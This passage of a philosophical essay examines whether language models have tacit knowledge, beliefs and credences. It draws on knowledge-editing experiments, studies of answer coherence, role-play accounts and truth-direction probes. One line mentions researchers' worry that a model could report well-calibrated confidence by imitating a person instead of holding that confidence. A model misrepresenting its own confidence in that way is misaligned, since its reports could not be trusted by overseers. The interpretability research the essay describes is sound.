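However, injuries don't remove sentences at random. If a speaker had stored the whole list in order, with all the sentences about John next to each other, one injury could remove exactly those. But the ten sentences containing *F* would then be in ten different places, and a single injury would be unlikely to remove all ten and nothing else. To rule out an ordered list, we would therefore want to see some injuries remove exactly the sentences containing one predicate, and others remove exactly the sentences containing one name.

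A third kind of evidence comes from revision. Suppose we tell a speaker that *Fb* means that Henry, not Harry, is bald. If she has one state for *b*, she should also start to interpret *Gb* and the eight other sentences with *b* as being about Henry. If she has a list, only her interpretation of *Fb* should change.

These tests can't separate every pair of theories. We could remove the last of the 21 axioms, the rule for combining words, and build that rule into the axiom for each predicate, so that *F* followed by a name means that whoever the name stands for is bald. Losing or revising a word would then affect the same ten sentences as before. To tell the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom one, we would need something like an injury that destroyed only the ability to combine words.

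Linguists face the same difficulty with real languages. Gross describes two accounts of "Smith swam yesterday". On the first, the sentence means roughly that "Smith swims" was true at some time yesterday. On the second, it means that there was an event of Smith's swimming the day before the speaker spoke. Speakers' judgements may not settle which account is right, so the philosopher Peter Ludlow looked to evidence about how people acquire and lose language.

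### Davies's common causes

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general criterion. A theory may group several inputs and outputs into one pattern, such as hearing any of the ten sentences with *a* and interpreting it as being about John. Davies calls a physical system causally systematic relative to that pattern if it contains a component that acts as a "causal common factor" in all of these cases. The 21-axiom theory uses the same axiom about *a* to derive the meanings of all ten sentences, and a speaker tacitly knows this axiom only if one component helps to cause all ten interpretations. In measurement terms, the mapping from the theory to the speaker has to preserve common causes.

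Systematicity is always relative to a pattern. Even a speaker who has memorised the list must recognise *Fa* whether it is spoken in a high voice or a low one. If one component handles *Fa* in every voice, she is systematic relative to that pattern and has tacit knowledge of the axiom for *Fa*, but not of an axiom about *a*.

This criterion gives an answer to Quine. Two sets of rules that predict the same behaviour can differ in which cases they group together, and so in what should happen when someone alters a component. We need causal evidence to choose between them. The word "know" doesn't help, because "She knows what *Fa* means" is true of both of Evans's speakers. The ascription of tacit knowledge distinguishes the speakers only because Evans and Davies made its truth depend on causal structure.

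Saying that a speaker tacitly knows an axiom is still a weaker claim than saying that the speaker has an internal representation with the axiom as its content. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to have a meaning, but the component between them need not have one that we could put into words.

### Budding's test for language models

Budding applies Davies's account to the example of a network that completes sentences about where the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are. The network may have memorised each sentence with its ending, or it may have one component that contributes whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording, and another that does the same for the Brandenburg Gate. The network would tacitly know where the Eiffel Tower is only in the second case.

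Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do. The processing must be causally systematic. Inputs that belong together must also share a property that the system can detect and that sends them to the same component, a requirement Davies calls syntactic structure. He thought neural networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. The pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no fixed pattern marks every input about coffee. He considered tacit-knowledge descriptions of such networks only approximately true.

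Budding replies that we don't need an identical property. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She proposes that this similarity is enough, because the network can then process similar inputs in similar ways.

This reply is only partly convincing. In a standard transformer, the first layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust the vector to the context. The input therefore does contain an identical mark for "coffee", but not for two descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that have no words in common. Closeness is also a weak guide to processing. "Paris" and "Rome" have similar meanings, but a model has to treat them differently to answer questions about capitals. Only experiments can show whether similar inputs share a component.

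Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Meng and colleagues. They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the multi-layer perceptrons of the middle layers were important. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one such layer so that, when the model processed the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the layer's output led to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

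If the change affected a common cause, the model should give the new answer for other wordings too, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same. The second requirement is needed because the final layer of a network takes part in every answer and would otherwise count as a common cause of all of them. Meng and colleagues reported that their edits carried over well to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding concludes that there is compelling, though preliminary, evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

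She also gives reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated answers. One unit in a network often takes part in many processes, so the component for a given fact may have no sharp boundary. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the restoration method had located the fact.

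The last finding limits what a successful edit can show. An edit that carries over to paraphrases shows that they all pass through the edited layer in a similar form. This is evidence of a common cause, and it makes pure memorisation of sentences unlikely. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J had stored the location of the Eiffel Tower in that layer. A post office can redirect all letters for one address without having held any record of that address, and the edited layer likewise need not have stored the original location.

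### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Many philosophers object that tacit knowledge isn't really knowledge, because someone can have it without the belief and justification that ordinary knowledge requires, or without the necessary concepts. For example, a child who follows a rule about noun phrases has no concept of a noun phrase. Evans himself emphasised that such states are too specialised to be beliefs, because they serve a single purpose, such as understanding sentences, whereas a belief can serve any number of purposes.

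Budding leaves this debate aside and keeps the term because Davies and AI researchers already use it. The structural claim does not depend on the term. If we say only that one component helps to cause a speaker's understanding of all ten sentences with *a*, the evidence from learning, loss and revision supports the claim equally well.

But defenders who reply in this way can no longer treat the two kinds of knowledge as interchangeable. Gross shows how much they can differ. A German speaker who has said "Es sind Äpfel im Kühlschrank" can explain to a learner that "Äpfel" means apples, and this knowledge is part of her reason for choosing the words. According to some semantic theories, she also tacitly knows that the German equivalent of "every person ponders" is true if and only if the number of people who do not ponder is zero. She could discover that only from the kind of evidence a linguist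 would use. So when people say that a language model knows, in the ordinary sense, where the Eiffel Tower is, they are not yet making a claim about common causes.

Meng and colleagues may have edited something closer to a belief than a rule of grammar is. In one of Budding's examples, researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then writes that someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. The altered fact seems to have combined with others the model had learned, as Stich expects beliefs to do. A single example does not show that the fact is available for reasoning in general.

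### What it would take to know how to add

"The model knows how to add" usually means the model gets sums right. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call this kind of knowledge "instrumental" and define it by the ability to perform tasks. They contrast it with "worldly" knowledge, which relies on an inner model whose structure matches that of the world. They think a language model could translate between languages with little worldly knowledge, because it may have learned how words and phrases correspond without learning much about the things they describe.

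Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. A person who pictured the objects would answer both questions the same way. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, given the text it had learned from. In Davies's terms, apparently no common cause controlled the answers to both wordings. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows that someone can have good grounds for ascribing an ability and still be wrong about the process behind it.

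A model that can add could have stored the answers or learned a general procedure. A list of the sums of any two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Adding column by column requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. For numbers up to 999, the list grows to a million entries, while the procedure stays the same.

All three of Evans's tests apply. A researcher could leave some sums out of the training data, as Othello-GPT's developers did with part of the game tree, and see whether the model gets them right. She could also disable the component that supplies 7 + 8, if there is one. If the model uses the same component for both columns, it should then fail on the 200 sums with 7 and 8 in the units column and the 200 with 7 and 8 in the tens column. Four sums, such as 77 + 88, are in both groups, so there should be 396 failures. If each column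 has its own component, disabling one should cause only 200 failures. She could also alter the component so that 7 + 8 yields 16. The model should then answer 76 for 27 + 48 and 160 for 70 + 80. In a model with a list, changing the entry for 7 + 8 would not affect the answer to either sum.

Success on new sums would rule out a simple list, but the model might still not be adding column by column. It could estimate the size of the answer and work out the last digit separately. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in roughly this way. Such a model would know how to add without tacitly knowing the rule for carrying. A model could also have memorised common sums and use a procedure for the rest. The ascription "knows how to add" is compatible with all of these, and becomes a claim about structure only when someone specifies a procedure.

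Some researchers study know-how in language models by sorting the information that questions require. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, had GPT-4 divide the reasoning for each benchmark question into facts, which they called declarative knowledge, and a general plan, which they called procedural knowledge. They then gave 32 models the facts, the plan or both as hints, and measured the share of errors that each hint removed:

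score = (errors without the hint − errors with the hint) / errors without the hint.

Plans helped more than facts on only three of the 13 datasets, two of elementary arithmetic and one of common-sense questions. On one of the arithmetic datasets, plans helped more than twice as much as facts. On harder school mathematics, facts helped about three times as much as plans. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the models could not follow complicated plans.

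These results concern two kinds of information that a question can call for. They are not evidence that a model has two kinds of inner state, and Li and colleagues deliberately avoided probing for any. Both hints were text in the prompt, and a plan that someone can write out is quite unlike HM's skill at mirror tracing. The counterpart of HM's case would be a change to the weights after which a model could still add but could no longer state how many days are in a week, and another change that did the opposite.

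## Predicting language models by ascribing beliefs to them

If we tell a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu, we can predict that it will say Lu teaches students, does research and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this example to show how convenient it is to ascribe beliefs to a language model. To make the prediction, we only have to suppose that the model believes what we told it and has the usual beliefs about professors of French history. A full explanation would refer to the training data and the weights, but nobody could work through it to predict the next answer.

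We can make this prediction without claiming anything about how the model's processing is organised, whereas someone who ascribes tacit knowledge does make such a claim. The prediction's success is evidence about the model's internal states only if a model with the right states would be more likely to behave this way than a model without them.

### Whether researchers mean it literally

In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts "knows" and "believes" as convenient shorthand for describing language models, but worries that people will take these words too seriously. He thinks that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are likely to follow ours in human text.

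Keeling and Street argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers already mean it literally when they ascribe credences, or degrees of confidence in a proposition, to language models. Researchers talk, for example, about a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If "the model is 75 per cent confident" were shorthand for a token probability, they would talk only about its confidence in which token comes next. Researchers who want honest models also warn that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if they think the model might have a confidence of its own.

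Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They take credences to be real states that help to cause behaviour, so they look for behaviour that such states would explain best. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by outputting "move left" and "move right" can later describe the layout. It may have credences about where things are, or it may have picked up statistical patterns in language that are enough for the task. Researchers can also use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street note that this would be possible even if the activations reflected desires that happened to be correlated with the truth.

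### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through the meaning of the words that models produce. They consider the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the author of the original page referred to him. The new sentences that models write are not a serious problem for this view. If a simple program replaced "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the new sentence would be false but meaningful, because its words and grammar both come from human text.

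New names are harder to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for that person, it wrote about "Marion Starlight". Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the task required a name that nobody had used for him before. On a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people who introduce a name must intend to use it for somebody. If GPT-4 had such an intention, the theory explains how the name refers.

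Someone who denies that models have intentions can look for human ones instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- The raters whose feedback shaped the model. But models without this training could probably do the task too.
- The developers. A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought of, and the reading has a meaning because of what its makers intended. But suppose one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure sentence probabilities. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
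- The user. But a program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the same request, and the name would still seem to refer.
- The readers. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, yet it would not be an English word.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nonetheless defends an account based on the intentions behind a model's design. Lederman and Mahowald are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the invented names don't refer to anything. They conclude that the names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

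We can learn little from the Robespierre example about how GPT-4 produced the text, because a program could have taken a short biography of Robespierre and replaced his name throughout. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. This model would have no earlier description to copy, so it would have to keep track of which name goes with which part. But it could do this by rereading its own output.

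Their conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because they favour an interpretationist view of belief, like Dennett's. They judge an ascription by how accurate its predictions are, how many kinds of situation it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Ascribing beliefs to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, fails this test even if ELIZA fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a look-up table predicts its mistakes better. Harvey Lederman and Simon Goldstein apply a similar view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues both from what researchers have found inside models and from the models' dispositions to act.

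### Arguments that there is nothing behind the behaviour

Sceptics often try to explain a model's behaviour without mentioning beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of doing this.

The robustness strategy uses language models' failures as evidence that they lack the capacities their successes suggest. If a student gets full marks on her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. Similarly, language models have failed to count the letters "r" in "strawberry". They have also given the standard answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was the parent who died. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model can fail at a task even if it has the relevant capacity. The model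 receives "strawberry" as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters. People also make mistakes like the one about the surgeon. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

A pattern of failures can be good evidence about how a model works, even though isolated failures prove little. If changing the names in a puzzle regularly changes the model's answer, the model is probably using a method that depends on the names.

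The etiological strategy appeals to how a model came to behave as it does. For example, a sceptic might say that the model is only predicting the next token, so there is no need to ascribe beliefs to it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the sceptic's explanation must be both incompatible with the one that mentions beliefs and better than it. Next-token prediction is usually compatible with having beliefs. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is both next-token prediction and arithmetic, and a network could learn to add because adding improves its predictions. The sceptic's explanation is also uninformative, since it fits any output. The hypothesis that a model matches superficial patterns is a better rival, because it predicts that small changes to a task will cause errors.

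Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously ascribe mental states to language models when a plausible account of those states has modest requirements. They give Fodor's account as an example. Its requirements are weaker than those for consciousness, but they still include an internal state with the right content and causes. Behaviour can therefore justify ascribing a belief in Fodor's sense only to the extent that it is evidence of such a state.

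### Problems with measuring confidence

To test whether ascribed beliefs predict a model's behavior, researchers need a way to find out what it believes. Keeling and Street raise doubts about the three usual methods in their third claim.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But the software picks tokens at random, weighted by probability, so the same question might produce "75%" one time and "90%" another.

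Researchers can instead ask many times and count the answers. If a model names Fincher as the director in 95 trials out of 100, they infer a confidence of about 95 per cent. However, the count depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, and "yes" has a probability of 0.75 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 its probability is 0.90, and at *T* = 2 it is about 0.63. The user can change all these numbers without changing the network, so they can't all be the model's confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. They still see no established reason to think that the frequency of an answer tracks a credence.

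The third method takes the model's confidence directly from its output probabilities. If we ask whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, we should add the probabilities of "Yes" and "absolutely", since they express the same answer, and presumably ignore "triangle". But if "Yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, no obvious rule combines them into one degree of confidence. The numbers can also change if we reword the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

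These are good reasons not to equate a model's confidence with any single answer. But we could still treat confidence as a hidden quantity that many answers reflect imperfectly.

### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), take this approach. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about two conditions in a social-science experiment and judged which had produced the higher average result.

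Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The model answered with a number, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. Another prompt asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining twelve asked for decisions in three framings, with four versions of each:

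- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who maximises expected value should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability in all three. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one point breaks even at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20 per cent when *r* is 4.

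Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, *z*, could predict all 16 answers. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief, for example that this patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, where *a* = 1 means "yes", they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z).

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which are constant across the cases in a domain, while *z* varies by case. The model is equally likely to output "yes" or "no" when logit(*z*) = −α/β, and β determines how sharply it switches between them.

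Suppose the switch comes at *z* = 0.2. If β is 2, the model says "yes" 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 16 per cent when *z* is 0.1. If β is 8, the figures are about 99 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models had gradual, noisy curves and stronger ones came closer to a sharp threshold.

The test requires the formula to be simple. If any relation between *z* and the answers were allowed, a single number could encode any behaviour, just as a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Smolin and Wilder also require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely.

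They estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly (guessing gives 0.5). The highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They excluded any case in which one of a model's 16 answers was unreadable, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

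In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder checked whether the predictions carried over to new kinds of question. They estimated shared values of α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed the framing and the domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models, which often behaved differently in framings that should have been equivalent. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the matching decision in another framing, though Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this.

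They also gave each case a second hidden number. If a model used one estimate when it stated probabilities and a different one when it bet, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. Replacing the straight line in the formula with a more flexible rising curve did not help either.

Smolin and Wilder predicted the best models' decisions from a single stated probability, and this gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance performance they obtained from all the other answers. Asking a strong model for its confidence is therefore a good way to predict its decisions, at least in these tasks. This bears directly on Keeling and Street's doubts, but it does not show that the model has a credence in their sense, which would be an inner cause of both the report and the decisions.

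Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models behave. They computed *z* from the models' answers and did not look for it in the activations. They add that models may form beliefs by different mechanisms than humans do. Each of their tasks involved only one decision about one unknown fact with two possible values.

### From coherent answers to a shared variable

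*z* might nevertheless correspond to something in the network. When a model reads a patient's profile, it might compute an internal variable for the risk of disease and use it to answer questions about both screening and bets. Or it might have a separate mechanism for each kind of question.

Suppose we consider these two hypotheses equally likely before seeing the results. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. If coherent answers have a probability of 0.9 given a shared variable and 0.3 given separate mechanisms, the ratio is 3, so observing them raises the odds on a shared variable from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. But if training would produce coherent answers either way, their probability given separate mechanisms might be 0.8. The ratio is then only 1.125, and the probability of a shared variable rises from 50 to 53 per cent.

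The second probability is probably high, because all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile. Two accurate thermometers in a room agree without being connected, because both respond to the air temperature. Similarly, if training had made each of a model's mechanisms good at its own kind of question, their answers would mostly agree. Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more coherent fits this explanation as well as it fits a shared variable.

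On the other hand, separate mechanisms would have to weigh the evidence in much the same way. If the one for bets gave more weight to age and the one for screening gave more weight to high blood pressure, they would rank some patients differently. A second hidden number did not improve predictions, which is some evidence against this. The success with new framings adds less than it might seem to, because although bets were new to the statistical formula that Smolin and Wilder used for prediction, a language model has presumably read about many bets.

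Shared mistakes would be more informative. If two thermometers are wrong by the same amount at the same times, they probably have a common part. A researcher could look for an irrelevant detail that raises the model's stated probability when added to a patient's profile, then check whether the model's screening decisions and bets shift to match. Suppose a matching shift has a probability of 0.8 given a shared variable and 0.2 given separate mechanisms. The odds of 1.125 to 1 in favor of a shared variable would then become 4.5 to 1. The estimate of 0.2 could again be too low, since separate mechanisms might have learned the same bias from the same texts.

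Grzankowski and colleagues' first condition is useful here. We can't tell which hypothesis is true from the fact that developers trained the network to predict tokens, because both hypotheses describe ways a network might do that. And if there is a shared variable, its content is still uncertain. It could represent the probability of kidney disease, or just how unhealthy the patient sounds.

The common cause might also be in the text the model writes. Smolin and Wilder asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A model could write that the patient's risk is about 15 per cent and then compare this with the threshold in the question. If it wrote a similar figure each time, the estimate would link its answers across prompts. The network would still have to produce that figure, but it would not need a single internal variable that directly controls every decision.

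### Whose belief it is

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions. It says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that we think of it as playing the part of someone who has an object in mind.

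On this view, we can predict the chatbot the way we predict a character in a novel, without supposing that anything really has the character's beliefs. Shevlin objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that companies design chatbots to seem human, so users find it hard to keep treating the beliefs as fictional, and that role play normally requires somebody to play the role. Shevlin prefers to treat language models as minimal cognitive agents, which may have states like beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

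The first objection is about users and does not show that the beliefs are real. The second is stronger, but words like "plays" may only be metaphors for how the network produces text. Some process in the network must keep a character's lines consistent, and that process might or might not involve beliefs held by the network itself.

Wilder writes in a blog post that the believer could be the base model, the model together with a developer's standing instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. If a model behaves very differently under different personas, we could regard it as a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs. We could also suppose that a single agent underlies all the personas, in which case some of the inconsistencies between them might count against its having coherent beliefs.

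Smolin and Wilder tested two of these possibilities with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five pieces of reasoning. After each piece, they asked five times for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variance in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So if the reasoning led to suspicion of a Werewolf player called Jamie, the answers after it tended to reflect that suspicion, while answers after different reasoning might not.

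In another experiment, they generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. They could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning usually helped too. Copies of a network therefore tend to share beliefs, in Smolin and Wilder's behavioural sense, but beliefs can also develop within a single conversation. The experiment did not compare personas.

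Part of what links a model's answers within one conversation is visible in the text. A reader who sees that the model has just called Jamie's accusations suspicious can predict its vote without looking inside it. A researcher who wants to find the corresponding inner state must first decide whose belief she is looking for. A belief that belongs to one conversation may appear only in the activations for that text, not in the weights that every copy of the model shares.

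## Looking for beliefs in a model's activations

Herrmann and Levinstein think it would make sense to say that a language model has beliefs if it tagged each sentence it processed as true or false and used the tag to produce its output. For several years, researchers have searched models' activations for such a tag. They use the word "believes" to specify what to look for, treat measurements of the activations as the evidence, and ascribe the belief only if the measurements support it. This reverses the inferences from words and behaviour to inner states, such as concluding that a model contains a representation because it is described as believing that Paris is in France.

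Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people understood one another's beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain, but they think language models put us in an unusual position. If someone would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows, we can infer that she thinks rain is more likely, because she wants the dollar. A model cannot receive the dollar and might not want it. But researchers can read every activation in the model, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting point.

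Researchers now have more behaviour to study. As Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, some systems now use search engines, write code and send emails. Smolin and Wilder could also predict capable models' bets from the probabilities the models stated, even though the bets had no real payouts. But we still can't tell from a bet or an email what produced it.

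### Reading truth from a list of numbers

To look for a representation of truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each through the model and record its activations, usually at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. They then train a probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

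where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more probable the probe makes it that the statement is true. Researchers call this a truth direction.

According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), such a probe can detect whether the model believes a statement that was not in the training data. But the labels record what is true, not what the model believes. Suppose a model mistakenly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect truth probe would classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, while a perfect belief probe would classify it as believed. Researchers who train a probe on truth labels and interpret its output as belief assume that the model is right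 about most of the statements.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend this assumption as a starting point. They compare it to the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed for interpreting a stranger whose language we don't speak. We first assume that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and later find out where she is wrong. Researchers should likewise begin with facts that a model has had ample opportunity to learn.

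Datasets of settled facts make it hard to tell whether a probe detects truth, because many other properties correlate with truth in them. Most true statements in such a dataset are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. Suppose that truth and popular belief agree on 97 per cent of the statements. A probe that perfectly detects popular belief, and nothing else, will then score 97 per cent as a truth probe. Testing it on popular myths would reveal the mistake, but a dataset of plain facts may contain none.

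Herrmann and Levinstein found a simpler failure in earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent (guessing gives about 50), even though they had let the probes train on other negated sentences.

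A later finding by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede describe, suggests how this can happen. The model's activations seem to register truth along two directions. Along a general direction *g*, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other direction, *p*, the difference is reversed for negated statements. In simplified form, the step from false to true is

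*g* + *p* for affirmative statements, and

*g* − *p* for negated ones.

A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will tend to learn the direction *g* + *p*. On negated statements, its scores for true and false sentences then differ by

(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|².

If *g* and *p* have the same length, the difference is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If *p* is longer, the probe gets most of them wrong. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could still find *g*, so the first probe's failure would not mean that the model no longer represented which statements were true.

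### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about facts we expect the model to know, since we ascribe beliefs partly to explain the model's success. A direction that separates statements about cities from statements about animals would fail this condition because it does no better than chance at separating true statements from false ones, even though the model may well use it all the time.

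To be coherent, the representation has to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Azaria and Mitchell's probes do not meet this condition, because their outputs are unreliable when a negation is added.

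Coherence has one practical advantage over accuracy, which is that researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should still give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to one. Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without truth labels. For a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, their method minimises

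[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that avoids inconsistency by answering 0.5 every time. Many properties other than truth pass this test. In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true and its negation is false. A probe that detected what is true in the stories would therefore be as coherent as one that detected what is actually true. Herrmann and Levinstein also found Burns and colleagues' method fragile.

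Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A representation would fail this requirement if the direction that marked true statements about cities marked false statements about numbers, because a researcher could not read it without first knowing the subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic. A model could track truth by a different mechanism for each subject and so have beliefs in some sense, but it would not have a single representation of truth.

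*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests whether truth directions are universal in two ways. One test measures the angle between the directions found on two tasks, and the other checks whether a probe trained on one task works on the second. These tests can give different results. For example, suppose true statements raise two separate activations on both tasks. A probe that reads only the first activation is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet each works on the other's data. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore better evidence against universal truth directions than a large angle is.

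Some of the evidence against uniformity comes from *The Geometry of Truth*, where Marks and Tegmark (2023) found cases in which the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a unified feature for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this evidence only weak, and expect that better methods might find a representation that is uniform in a more complicated way. For example, a model might evaluate "A and B" by first evaluating A and B separately, so that the answer for the whole sentence appears in a later layer.

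The last condition, use, is that the model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, as Belinkov's experiment with a useless linguistic property showed. For a grammatical property, we can predict the effect of an intervention. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". It is harder to say what should follow from a changed belief, because an honest witness and a liar both benefit from knowing the facts but say different things.

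### Steering along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use a supposed representation of truth. They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false, shifted the activations from the supposed pattern for truth to the pattern for falsity, or the other way round, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark found that these shifts could reverse how sufficiently large models treated a statement, and that truth directions carried over between datasets.

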